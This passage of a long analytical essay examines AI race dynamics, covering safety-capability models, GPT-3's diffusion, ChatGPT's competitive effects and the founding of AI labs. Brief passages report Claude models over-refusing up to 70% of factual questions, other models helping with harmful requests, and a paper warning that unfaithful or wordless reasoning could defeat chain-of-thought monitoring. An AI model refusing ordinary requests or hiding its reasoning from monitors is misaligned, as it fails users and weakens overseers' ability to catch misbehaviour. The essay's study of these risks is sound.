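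More hostile states may already be using their most powerful technology, so they have less room to take further risks and a safety improvement is more likely to help. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe therefore suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share their results until they can reduce the danger substantially. Researchers could also focus on making the weaker version of the technology safer, which would encourage states to use it instead.

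A shared method may also make development cheaper in general, for example by making better use of chips. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied the effect of cheaper computing power. In their model, safety rises with the computing power a developer spends on it, at a rate that depends on α, and performance does the same at a rate that depends on β. A third number, θ, measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Between identical developers, cheaper computing power makes a disaster more likely if

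θ > α/β.

If a developer multiplies its computing power for both purposes by *c*, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of *c* to the power α − θβ. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the developer starts with a 10% risk of disaster, or odds of 9 to 1 in favour of safety. If θ is 1.5 and the developer quadruples its computing power for both purposes, the odds fall to about 6.4 to 1 and the risk rises to 14%. If θ is 0.5, the risk falls to 7%. Jensen and colleagues did not prove the general result, but it held for every set of values they tested.

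None of these models measures how strongly AI companies actually respond to safer methods. The models also omit a benefit pointed out by a commenter on *Notes on risk compensation*, which is that safety research helps developers agree on how large the risks are. Agreement matters because the developer that most underestimates the danger may be the one that presses ahead. Shared tests could therefore reduce the risk of disaster even if developers responded to better safety methods by building more capable systems.

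### What rivals have shared since 2025

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. Both companies turned off some of their external safeguards for the tests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often but made more mistakes. Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as its own models or better in most respects, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests, including some about biological weapons.

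These tests gave each company evidence about its rival that did not depend on the rival's own account. But they covered only models already available to customers. The companies did not share their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training data or unreleased systems, so the tests could not show whether either was being careful with its next model. The companies remained rivals, and that August Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, but would still allow access for safety evaluations.

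Another joint effort concerned a safety method that competition could undermine. In July 2025, more than 40 researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs that a model plans to misbehave. The paper warned that this method might stop working if companies trained models in ways that made the written reasoning less faithful to how the models reach their answers, or adopted designs that reason without words. A developer might do either to get a more capable or cheaper model.

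The researchers asked developers to measure how well they could monitor their models' reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train and release models. The request gave rivals a common aim but did not commit any company to giving up a more capable design. The paper also did not reveal how the companies trained their models.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, handles information that is too sensitive to publish. In March 2025 it announced that all its members, which by then included Amazon and Meta, had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their most advanced systems. A company that learns of a new attack on a rival's model can check whether its own model is vulnerable before the attack becomes widely known. The forum publishes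 some general technical reports, but outsiders cannot see most of what its members share or how much they withhold.

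## Public demonstrations of AI capability before ChatGPT and how rivals responded

Developers also learn from rivals that aren't trying to help them. In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper about GPT-3, a language model far larger than its predecessors, but kept the model on its own servers. Within two years, companies in Britain, South Korea, Israel, China and the United States had built models of similar size.

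A public demonstration can speed up rivals in three ways. It proves that something is possible, shows roughly how the developer did it, and helps researchers at other companies persuade their managers to fund the work. Suppose a project would cost a company $10 million and be worth $50 million if it worked. If managers put the chance of success at 10%, they expect to get back $5 million and turn the project down, even if their own researchers believe in it. Once a rival has succeeded, they may put the chance at 80% and expect $40 million. Withholding the model does not prevent any of this, because managers only need to believe that it exists.

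### AlphaGo and China's plan for AI

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that many experts had thought this was a decade away. DeepMind had already described its method in the journal *Nature*. Fortune (2016) reported that by the end of March a Chinese team was planning to challenge AlphaGo that year. A year after Lee's defeat, the Chinese company Tencent's program Fine Art won the leading computer Go tournament. But Facebook had been working on Go before AlphaGo's success became public, so strong rival programs would probably have appeared anyway.

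AlphaGo is better known for its supposed effect on the Chinese government. In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Quartz reported that defeats at Go had helped inspire the plan, based on what two unnamed professors who had advised the government told the *New York Times*. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) cites the same *Times* article for the professors' description of AlphaGo as a "Sputnik moment". Kai-Fu Lee told a similar story in an essay published by Asia Society, mentioning 280 million Chinese viewers. Lee was investing in Chinese AI companies, so he had a reason to play up the country's enthusiasm.

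The comparison with Sputnik explains how a game could affect policy. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Americans learned from the satellite both that they were behind in rocketry and that rocketry was critical. A country that learns only one of these has less reason to act.

However, much of the Chinese plan was older than the match. Ding calls it a myth that China's AI planning began in 2017. The government had linked AI to its "Internet Plus" programme, which began in 2015, and published a robotics plan in April 2016, so soon after the match that officials must have started drafting it beforehand. The Diplomat's *China's AI Agenda Advances* (2018) accepts that AlphaGo was a partial cause but notes how closely the plan resembled a 2015 proposal by Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu. Chinese AI researchers even dated the plan 2015–2030 in a paper described by Synced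 (2020), though this may be a mistake.

Other explanations for China's AI plan don't involve AlphaGo. *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) never mentions it, and traces the plan to China's tradition of central planning and to a science ministry that was losing influence and hoped AI would keep it relevant. Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* describes three AI reports that the Obama administration published in late 2016 as a second trigger. Some Chinese officials concluded from them that the United States was much further ahead in its planning.

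AlphaGo probably helped advocates of a national AI programme get money and attention for it, but it is unlikely to have given them the idea.

### GPT-2 and the people who copied it

OpenAI began its staged release of GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), until November. By May, researchers in Seattle had built Grover, a model of the same size that could write fake news and detect it. In August, two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, put their own copy of GPT-2 online. They had trained it with about $50,000 of computing power, which Google provided free.

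Gokaslan and Cohen argued that many others could do the same, and that researchers needed such models to learn how to detect machine-written text, so OpenAI's caution had given them a reason to copy the model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he would release his own version, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. He did not want to undermine the idea that developers should sometimes withhold their models. His version also turned out to be weaker than the original.

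OpenAI's caution thus provided three to six months before others had models of the same size. The next year Leahy helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to copy GPT-3 and publish the result.

### How models like GPT-3 spread

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, so copying it was far more expensive. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier studied how such models spread. He spent about 500 hours on the project, mostly in 2022, and consulted around 30 experts. He examined GPT-3 and eight similar models in detail and others more briefly. He counted a model as "GPT-3-like" if it predicted text, used all its parameters for every token, and took at least 10²³ calculations to train, about a third as many as GPT-3.

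The table gives his estimates for eight models that followed GPT-3, in order of when their training finished.

| Model | Developer | Country | Training finished | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | Britain | December 2020 | December 2021 |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | South Korea | By May 2021 | May 2021 |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | AI21 Labs | Israel | About June 2021 | August 2021 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | United States | About July 2021 | October 2021 |
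| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | China | About July 2021 | October 2021 |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu | China | About September 2021 | December 2021 |
| PaLM | Google | United States | About November 2021 | April 2022 |
| OPT-175B | Meta | United States | January 2022 | May 2022 |

DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 within seven months of the GPT-3 paper but kept it secret for another year. The first public model that might have matched GPT-3 was HyperCLOVA, which appeared after 12 months, although Cottier was only about 50% confident that it was as powerful. Most of these companies tried to improve on GPT-3 or adapt it to another language. The first successful attempt simply to reproduce it was Meta's OPT-175B, which took almost two years and scored about 2% lower on average.

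The companies gave different reasons for following OpenAI. DeepMind's researchers said OpenAI's work had inspired Gopher. Naver wanted to keep Korean AI from depending on foreign platforms, and advertised that its model was trained on 6,500 times as much Korean text as GPT-3. Meta wanted researchers to be able to study a large model directly, which OpenAI did not allow. Customers could use GPT-3 over the internet from June 2020, but they could not get the model itself. The students who copied GPT-2 had a motive similar to Meta's.

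Cottier concluded that publicity about GPT-3's capabilities sped up developers of similar models more than any other factor he studied. Free computing power from sponsors ranked second, and free software for training large models ranked third. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips they needed, but in his view they didn't appreciate how useful such a model would be or how predictably models improved with size.

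The published details of GPT-3 helped imitators less. Cottier estimates that knowing all the settings OpenAI used in training saved an imitator about 8% of its computing costs. EleutherAI copied the settings instead of testing its own, which saved it perhaps a month. The lack of free training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months and Meta by only two weeks. EleutherAI failed to reproduce GPT-3, mainly because it could not get enough chips. Secrecy about methods may therefore hold back a small group much more than a rich company, although a rich company is the more serious competitor.

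OpenAI had tried to limit attention to GPT-3. It delayed the GPT-3 paper by about four months, wrote it in a deliberately dry style and left out the usual blog post. For six weeks after publication, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their eventual peak. Interest rose sharply in July, when people with access began posting examples of GPT-3 writing working code.

### How much of this GPT-3 caused

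DeepMind and Google were already working on larger language models before the GPT-3 paper, so the dates alone don't prove that GPT-3 prompted their work. DeepMind began around the end of 2019, though it trained Gopher in November and December 2020, after the paper. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on Gopher, told Cottier that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". In January 2020, Google published Meena, a chatbot that had taken about a third as much computing power to train as GPT-3.

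OpenAI had given rivals another reason to build larger models that same month. Its researchers published scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model improves as its developer uses more computing power, data and parameters. According to these formulas, ten times as much computing power lowers a model's log-perplexity by about 11%. A careful reader could have concluded that a model like GPT-3 was worth building without seeing one. But the GPT-3 paper came out only four months after the scaling laws paper, barely long enough to prepare, train and test such a model, so it is hard to tell which paper persuaded a rival that started in the summer.

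Computing was also getting cheaper. Two weeks before the GPT-3 paper, Nvidia announced its A100 chip, which could be up to six times as efficient for this kind of work as the chip OpenAI had used. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B. Cheaper computing helps explain how AI21 Labs, a start-up that had raised about $35 million, could afford a model of this size. It explains much less about Google, which could have paid for one before GPT-3 appeared and still took about 18 months to produce PaLM.

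To estimate what would have happened otherwise, Cottier asked when people would have expected a model as large as GPT-3. The average trend in computing power pointed to June 2022, 25 months after the real date. Allowing for the fact that the largest models usually run well ahead of the average gave a gap of only two months. A researcher's remark that GPT-3 had pushed other companies forward by about a year gave 12. He weighted these answers at 30%, 50% and 20%, which makes

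0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months.

The average combines very different estimates from the methods, using weights based on his own judgement. He then lowered the figure for DeepMind and Google, partly because a former Google engineer told him that GPT-3 had been impressive but not surprising. His final guess is that GPT-3 sped up their work by six months, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between one and 18 months.

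That range includes both a trivial effect and a very important one. Cottier also warns that his database is incomplete and does not always use the most reliable sources. Even so, his estimates suggest that GPT-3 made its successors arrive months earlier, in a field that was already moving in the same direction.

### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

Image generators spread much faster. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, in April 2022 and gradually admitted users from a waiting list. Google presented a similar system, Imagen, in May but did not release it. Midjourney, a small independent company, opened its service to the public in July. On 22 August, less than five months after OpenAI's announcement, the start-up Stability AI and its partners released Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download and run on a good home computer.

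DALL-E 2 probably did little to prompt Stable Diffusion's release. Researchers in Munich had published the method behind Stable Diffusion in December 2021, four months before DALL-E 2 appeared. The volunteer group LAION had spent more than a year collecting the captioned images used to train Stable Diffusion. It was responding to OpenAI's systems from January 2021, the first DALL-E and CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text. OpenAI had published CLIP but not its training data, so LAION set out to build a public equivalent of the data. Stable Diffusion also used part of CLIP to process users' requests. It came out about 19 months after the first DALL-E, not much less time than Meta took to respond to GPT-3.

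Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, said he wanted to keep a few large companies from controlling this technology. He put the cost of training Stable Diffusion at about $600,000, a twentieth of Cottier's estimate for GPT-3's final training run. Cottier's finding that almost nobody outside well-funded companies could build a GPT-3-like model depended on that high cost. When training is cheap, a developer that withholds a model has much less control over who gets one.

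### Whether developers should demonstrate what they have

If demonstrations speed up rivals, a developer that worries about a race might prefer to show nothing. DeepMind delayed publishing Gopher, partly to limit the spread of a potentially harmful model. Cottier estimates that it could have published about nine months earlier than it did. During the delay, no one at another company could point to Gopher to argue for a larger budget.

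The main argument for demonstrating AI capabilities is that the public and governments cannot respond to something they have not seen. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) argued that a gradual series of releases gives people and institutions time to understand the technology and regulate it. Without earlier releases, the first system they saw might already be very dangerous. Secrecy also leaves decisions about the technology to the few people who know about it, who have a financial interest in the outcome. Christiano's defence of research on human feedback relied on a similar fear of sudden progress.

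The early demonstrations offer only modest support for this argument. If AlphaGo influenced the Chinese government, it led officials mainly to spend more on AI, although their plan also called for safety rules. GPT-3 had little visible effect on regulation. The AI law that the European Commission proposed in April 2021, almost a year after the GPT-3 paper, included no specific rules for general-purpose models. Rivals had reacted faster. By then, Gopher was already finished and Naver was about to announce HyperCLOVA.

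A developer could show a new model to governments in private to inform them without alerting its competitors, but officials might struggle to pass a law about something voters and most legislators had never seen. Developers can also demonstrate a model and keep its methods secret. Cottier thought it 70% likely that the leading companies would become more secretive, and they did. In March 2023 OpenAI announced GPT-4 without giving its size or explaining how it was trained, citing both competition and safety. Rivals had comparable models within about a year, which suggests keeping the method secret does not delay well-funded competitors for long once they know what to aim for.

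Delaying publication is risky for the developer too, because a rival may publish first and get the credit. Cottier thought developers should check whether they were in such a race. If nobody else would have produced a model like GPT-3 for another six months, OpenAI could have waited longer than it did and still been first. But it could not have known this, because its rivals were also keeping their work secret.

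### What ChatGPT changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and a million people signed up within five days. The model behind it was only a modest advance on those already available to software developers. Google had demonstrated its own conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021 but had not made it widely available, partly because false or offensive output could damage the company's reputation. Google's researchers therefore learned little from ChatGPT about what was possible or how to do it.

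Google's managers learned from ChatGPT that huge numbers of people wanted a chatbot and might use it instead of a search engine. In terms of the two-developer game, ChatGPT lowered *b*, the payoff from being careful while a rival is not. Google had lost little by waiting while no company had a popular chatbot. In December 2022 the *New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the public on 21 March. That month, Baidu also presented its own chatbot and Anthropic released Claude, which it had held back in 2022.

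Google responded to ChatGPT in less than four months, compared with 18 months for PaLM, its response to GPT-3. For PaLM, Google had to decide to build a larger model and then train it, whereas after ChatGPT it mainly had to decide to release something it already had. A popular product can therefore very quickly remove a safety margin that consists of finished systems companies have chosen not to sell. The haste also hurt Google when an advertisement for Bard contained a factual error about a space telescope, and the company's market value fell by about $100 billion in a day.

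ChatGPT also drew more attention from governments than GPT-3 had. Italy's data protection authority blocked it at the end of March 2023, the US Senate questioned Altman in May, and Britain held an international summit on AI safety in November. The European Union's member states had already begun to consider rules for general-purpose models, but those rules became one of the main disputes over the EU's AI law only after ChatGPT's release. Google, Baidu and Anthropic had all released their own chatbots by the time Italy blocked ChatGPT.

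## Founding new AI companies for the sake of safety

The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude both began as attempts to make AI safer. Their founders believed that somebody would build powerful AI even if they didn't, so careful people should be among the first to build it. A careful company that was among the leaders could do safety research on the most capable models, and legislators would be more likely to listen to it. It might also start a race to the top, in which one developer's higher standard leads rivals to raise theirs.

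Critics reply that every such company adds a competitor and brings more money and researchers into the race. The argument from inevitability is also incomplete because, even if powerful AI is certain to arrive, a new company can make it arrive sooner and leave everyone working on safety with less time.

### OpenAI and the fear of Google

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Elon Musk in an email that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages made public through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it.

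Google had bought DeepMind the year before, and Musk distrusted both companies. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he testified in 2026 that Google's co-founder Larry Page had once told him it would be fine for AI to wipe out humanity as long as AI survived. Musk said that when he objected, Page called him a "speciesist". This is only Musk's side of the conversation, but he expressed the same fear in emails from 2015. He wanted to call the new laboratory Freemind, as the opposite of DeepMind.

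The founders planned some safeguards. In October 2015 Altman suggested a safety board that would hold a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, according to *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). A month later he proposed, in an email that OpenAI has since published, bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety.

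Competition with Google affected OpenAI before it opened. The founders considered announcing $100 million in funding, but Musk thought this would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and proposed $1 billion. OpenAI's income in 2016 was about $13 million, so rivals saw a much richer competitor than the one that existed.

On the day OpenAI was announced, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to its entire staff. He proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, and the founding team's salaries soon rose from $175,000 to $275,000. Two months later, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman asked how far to go in matching other companies' pay, and Musk told him to go higher, or DeepMind would beat them. Some of this spending only moved researchers between companies, but it also made AI research more attractive to people in other fields,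 as critics of founding new companies would expect.

In January 2016 Musk received an email warning that OpenAI's plan to publish its work would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied to his colleagues that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, but that until then sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment. His reply addressed the danger of publishing too much, but nobody in the exchange asked whether another well-funded competitor might make DeepMind hurry.

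Rivalry with Google then weakened support for OpenAI's non-profit structure. A year after OpenAI's launch, Musk wrote that a non-profit might have been the wrong choice because it had less sense of urgency. In January 2018 he thought OpenAI would certainly fail against Google on its current path. Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to work for Musk at Tesla, argued that a laboratory that published its research but could not compete might make things worse, since Google could copy its advances for free. Musk wanted to attach OpenAI to Tesla, but he wrote in an email quoted by Fortune (2024) that even then the probability of being a counterweight to Google was small, though not zero.

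Musk left the board that February, after the other founders refused to give him lasting control. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 and took investment from Microsoft. In 2020, Altman told Musk that OpenAI could not match DeepMind without many billions of dollars. A laboratory that wants to stop a rich rival from winning needs comparable resources, and most people who can provide them want a return.

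### What the 2026 trial added

Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable purpose, went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late, as Ostrovsky (2026) reports in *Musk’s Failed OpenAI Lawsuit Underscores xAI’s Struggles*. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Musk said he would appeal, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

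The verdict therefore does not settle whether OpenAI abandoned its mission, and the court never considered whether founding OpenAI had made AI safer. SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial* quotes Gonzalez Rogers telling the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence".

The exhibits showed that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote the January 2016 warning. The earlier collection had blacked out his name. The exhibits also showed how hostile the rivalry had become. In February 2018 Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk who later joined OpenAI's board, told him there was very little chance of a good future unless somebody slowed Hassabis down. Musk doubted that he himself could do much.

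Brockman and Sutskever had a similar fear about Musk. In September 2017 they wrote to him that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that creating a structure in which he could become the dictator would be a bad idea. Altman testified that the co-founders had agreed no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

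These exhibits give an uneven picture of OpenAI's early years because lawyers chose them to win a dispute about a charity. But private messages from the time are better evidence of the founders' motives than what the same people said in court with billions of dollars at stake. The messages suggest that the founders really did fear losing to Google, and that this fear was as much about who would control AI as about whether it would be safe.

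### Anthropic's case for working at the frontier

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 out of concern about rapid AI progress. Fortune quotes him as saying that they had no idea at first how they would make money. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) recounts that members of the founding team had developed scaling laws and then led the effort to train GPT-3. Cottier estimates that GPT-3 brought rivals' models forward by months, which suggests that these founders had contributed to the rapid progress that concerned them.

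"Core views on AI safety" gives four reasons for doing safety research on the largest models. The most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods, such as having a model criticise its own answers according to written principles, work only on large models. Researchers need to see how the dangers and the methods change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to produce convincing evidence of it.

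These are good reasons for safety researchers to have access to the best models, but weaker reasons for starting a company that builds them. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, tested each other's models in 2025 without having to train copies. However, outsiders need the developer's permission, and they usually cannot change how a model is trained. Researchers who want to compare training methods on a very large model have to join or start a company that can afford to train one.

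Anthropic acknowledged the difficulty, writing that safety research must not speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers working on outdated systems. It generally did not publish research that made models more capable. It also said that if AI safety turned out to be unsolvable, or nearly so, it would gather the evidence, sound the alarm and help direct the world's efforts towards stopping dangerous development.

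In *Anthropic*, his notes on the essay, Matuschak found this unpersuasive because it hardly mentioned incentives. He argued that founders, investors and employees would all have strong reasons to go faster, and that the essay did not explain how they would resist or why other companies would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. His first objection has become harder to answer as the company has grown. Kahn (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue. A company that size would lose an enormous amount by announcing that AI was too dangerous to build, although that loss would make its warning easier to believe than one from a critic with nothing to lose.

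### The decision not to release Claude in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and used it for safety research instead of selling it. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* reports that the company had only about 50 people and that Amodei knew a release could bring it fame and fortune. In February 2026 Amodei said he had feared starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he called the decision not to release Claude "very commercially expensive".

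This is the clearest case of an AI company giving up an advantage to slow a race. The evidence includes the fact that the model existed, and customers could not buy it, before ChatGPT's success made the cost of the decision obvious. Anthropic's March 2023 essay also described the decision, although Amodei remarked on its cost only after the company had become very successful.

Anthropic's restraint seems to have had little effect on the race. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March, explaining that the gap between Claude and other public systems had narrowed. So the restraint delayed a popular chatbot by about half a year at most, assuming Claude would have been as popular as ChatGPT.

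It may not have achieved even that. *The Atlantic* reported in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders told staff to launch a chatbot within weeks after word spread that Anthropic was developing one. If so, OpenAI hurried because Claude existed, even though Anthropic had not released it, much as GPT-3's existence was enough to persuade managers at other companies. OpenAI also had other reasons to release a chatbot, including learning from how people used it.

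According to *Prisoner's dilemma* (2024), Amodei has compared his choice to a prisoner's dilemma and said he wanted to change the conditions that punish responsible companies. If the situation was instead a stag hunt, Anthropic's restraint could have encouraged OpenAI to hold back too, but only if OpenAI had known about it and expected it to last. Anthropic made no public offer in 2022 to withhold Claude as long as other companies held back their models, so OpenAI had little to respond to.

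### Whether Anthropic promised to stay behind

Many of Anthropic's early supporters thought it had made a broader commitment. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, got the impression from talking to Amodei that the company would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. Others in the AI safety community remembered hearing something similar in 2022. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 and announced that its largest version outperformed other companies' models on most common tests, some of those supporters accused the company of breaking its word.

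Anthropic's defenders argued that it had never made such a promise. A person familiar with the company's thinking described a much looser early strategy, which was to consider each release carefully and advance capabilities when this helped safety research. Defenders also argued that Claude 3 hardly advanced the frontier, since it was only slightly better than GPT-4 on most tests and worse than a newer version on some.

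The public record supports the defenders on the wording. "Core views on AI safety" says that Anthropic tries to be thoughtful about demonstrating new capabilities, but does not promise to stay behind. It is harder to establish what Amodei said in private, and a listener could have mistaken a description of current plans for a promise. Investors were told something rather different. TechCrunch reported in April 2023 that an Anthropic fundraising document predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch up. If Anthropic believed this, it had a strong reason to try to be one of those companies.

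The ambiguity mattered because donors, investors and researchers relied on their reading of Anthropic's position when deciding whether to help a new competitor. They had good reason to ask if it would speed up the race, and a promise to stay behind would have addressed that concern. If they misunderstood, some may have supported a company they would otherwise have opposed. Staying slightly behind would also have been hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own argument for research on the most capable systems.

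### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Musk founded xAI in 2023, the same year he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He said he would have preferred a pause but thought it unrealistic, so he would try to build AI well himself. Altman had made the same argument to him eight years earlier, and OpenAI was now one of the companies Musk feared. In 2026 Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that Musk was creating a company in the same field "despite these risks".

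xAI is the weakest case for a careful newcomer. Its chatbot, Grok, has posted racist messages and produced sexual images of real people without their consent, as Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) noted. Ostrovsky reports that Grok was about five months behind OpenAI's best model in May 2026, and that Musk seemed to admit in court that xAI had partly trained its models on the outputs of OpenAI's.

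xAI added a great deal of computing power by building a data centre, Colossus 1, in 122 days. In May 2026 it agreed to let Anthropic take over the whole data centre. Money invested in one company founded to make AI safer therefore helped another grow. Musk had called Anthropic "evil", but after meeting its staff he wrote that nobody there had set off his evil detector.

Sutskever tried to avoid commercial pressure altogether. In June 2024, after leaving OpenAI, he founded Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues and said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. A company with no products cannot start a rush to release them, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. But Safe Superintelligence still competes for researchers, chips and money, and by April 2025 investors reportedly valued it at $32 billion. In late 2025 Sutskever said the plan might change, partly because there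 was value in letting people see powerful AI.

### What a newcomer has to achieve in the 2013 model

The 2013 race model offers a rough test of the founders' argument. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, Armstrong and colleagues put the risk of disaster at 1 − μ/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams, *e* is the enmity between them and μ is how much capability matters. With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams face a risk of 1/2, and adding a third team raises it to 2/3.

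The newcomer breaks even if it makes the teams less hostile. For the risk to return to 1/2, 1/(3*e*) has to equal 1/2, so enmity must fall to 2/3. The required fall depends on what the teams know:

| What the teams know | Risk with two teams, *e* = 1 | Enmity at which a third team breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Their own capability | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Everyone's capability | 0.67 | 0.75 |

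At an enmity of 2/3, a team values a rival's safe success a third as much as its own. Good intentions at the new company are not enough, because the older teams have to change their attitude too.

Several arrangements could lower enmity between teams. Under the windfall agreement that Bova and colleagues added to the model, lowering it from 1 to 2/3 would require every team to pledge a third of the prize to good causes and to value those donations as highly as its own profits. Companies could also own parts of one another. Court filings in 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic. If that were all Google stood to gain from a victory by Anthropic, its enmity towards the company would fall from 1 to 0.86. OpenAI's 2018 charter went further on paper, promising to stop competing with and start helping any careful project with compatible values that came close to building AGI before OpenAI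 did.

The founding records mostly suggest enmity between the companies. OpenAI's founders feared that a DeepMind victory would bring a dictatorship, which is close to an enmity of 1, where a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. DeepMind reacted to OpenAI by trying to hire its staff, and Anthropic began as a split from OpenAI. Shareholdings and data centre contracts have since given some of these companies an interest in each other's success, but they made these deals mainly because they needed money and chips.

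A newcomer could also try to reduce the risk by being more careful than the others. The 2013 model gives every team the same incentives, but it can be extended with a third team that always chooses complete safety. With μ = 1, *e* = 1, and no team knowing any team's exact capability, this third team wins only about 4% of races because complete safety lowers its score by a full point. The other two teams reduce their safety slightly, from 0.50 to 0.48, and the risk stays almost exactly at 1/2.

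If the careful team is also exceptionally able, with a capability between 1 and 2 instead of between 0 and 1, it wins about 60% of races. The other two then cut their safety to about 0.27, but the risk still falls to 0.29. This supports the founders' belief that a careful company has to be very good at building AI to make a difference. The benefit also depends on the company staying careful. A third team that drops its high standards under pressure acts like any other competitor, and the risk rises to 2/3 if its capability is ordinary.

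### What rivals copied, and what they might have done anyway

Rivals copied some of Anthropic's safety work. Anthropic published a frontier safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI published one that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. In October 2023 Anthropic described a way to pick out recognisable concepts in a language model's internal activity, and within a year researchers at both rivals had used related methods on their own models. Anthropic also endorsed the California bill that became the state's 2025 law requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks.

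It is hard to say how much of this needed a new company. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had helped develop the idea of such policies, and the British government asked developers for them before its summit in November 2023. Outside researchers were developing similar methods for studying models at the same time as Anthropic. In 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT rather than copy Anthropic's restraint. Copying a published framework is weaker evidence of a race to the top than copying that restraint would have been, because publishing a framework demands less of a company than delaying a product.

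The evidence that these companies sped up the race is easier to quantify. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT led Google to offer a chatbot it had held back, and by 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion. A funding round valued xAI at $230 billion, according to Newsday. But not all the money invested in these companies adds to the race, because investors might otherwise have put some of it into Google or into start-ups less interested in safety.

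Whether founding these companies improved safety depends on what Google would have done without OpenAI. Google had the researchers, the chips and an unreleased chatbot. It might have moved slowly for years with a long lead, which is the safest position in several of the race models. Or competition from Facebook or a Chinese company might have forced it to hurry. If Google had led alone, it might also have told the public much less about what its systems could do.

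The effect of founding Anthropic is even harder to judge, because it depends on what its founders would have done instead. If they had stayed at OpenAI, they might have persuaded it to wait before releasing ChatGPT, or they might have helped it build GPT-4 sooner. Emails and testimony can establish what founders intended and the order of events, but not which of these outcomes would have followed.

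## Clauses that let a developer lower its safeguards when a rival does, 2023 to 2025

A developer that promises to keep certain safeguards has to decide what to do if a rival doesn't have them. The frontier safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published since 2023 address this with competitor-dependent clauses, which adjust a developer's commitments based on what its rivals do.

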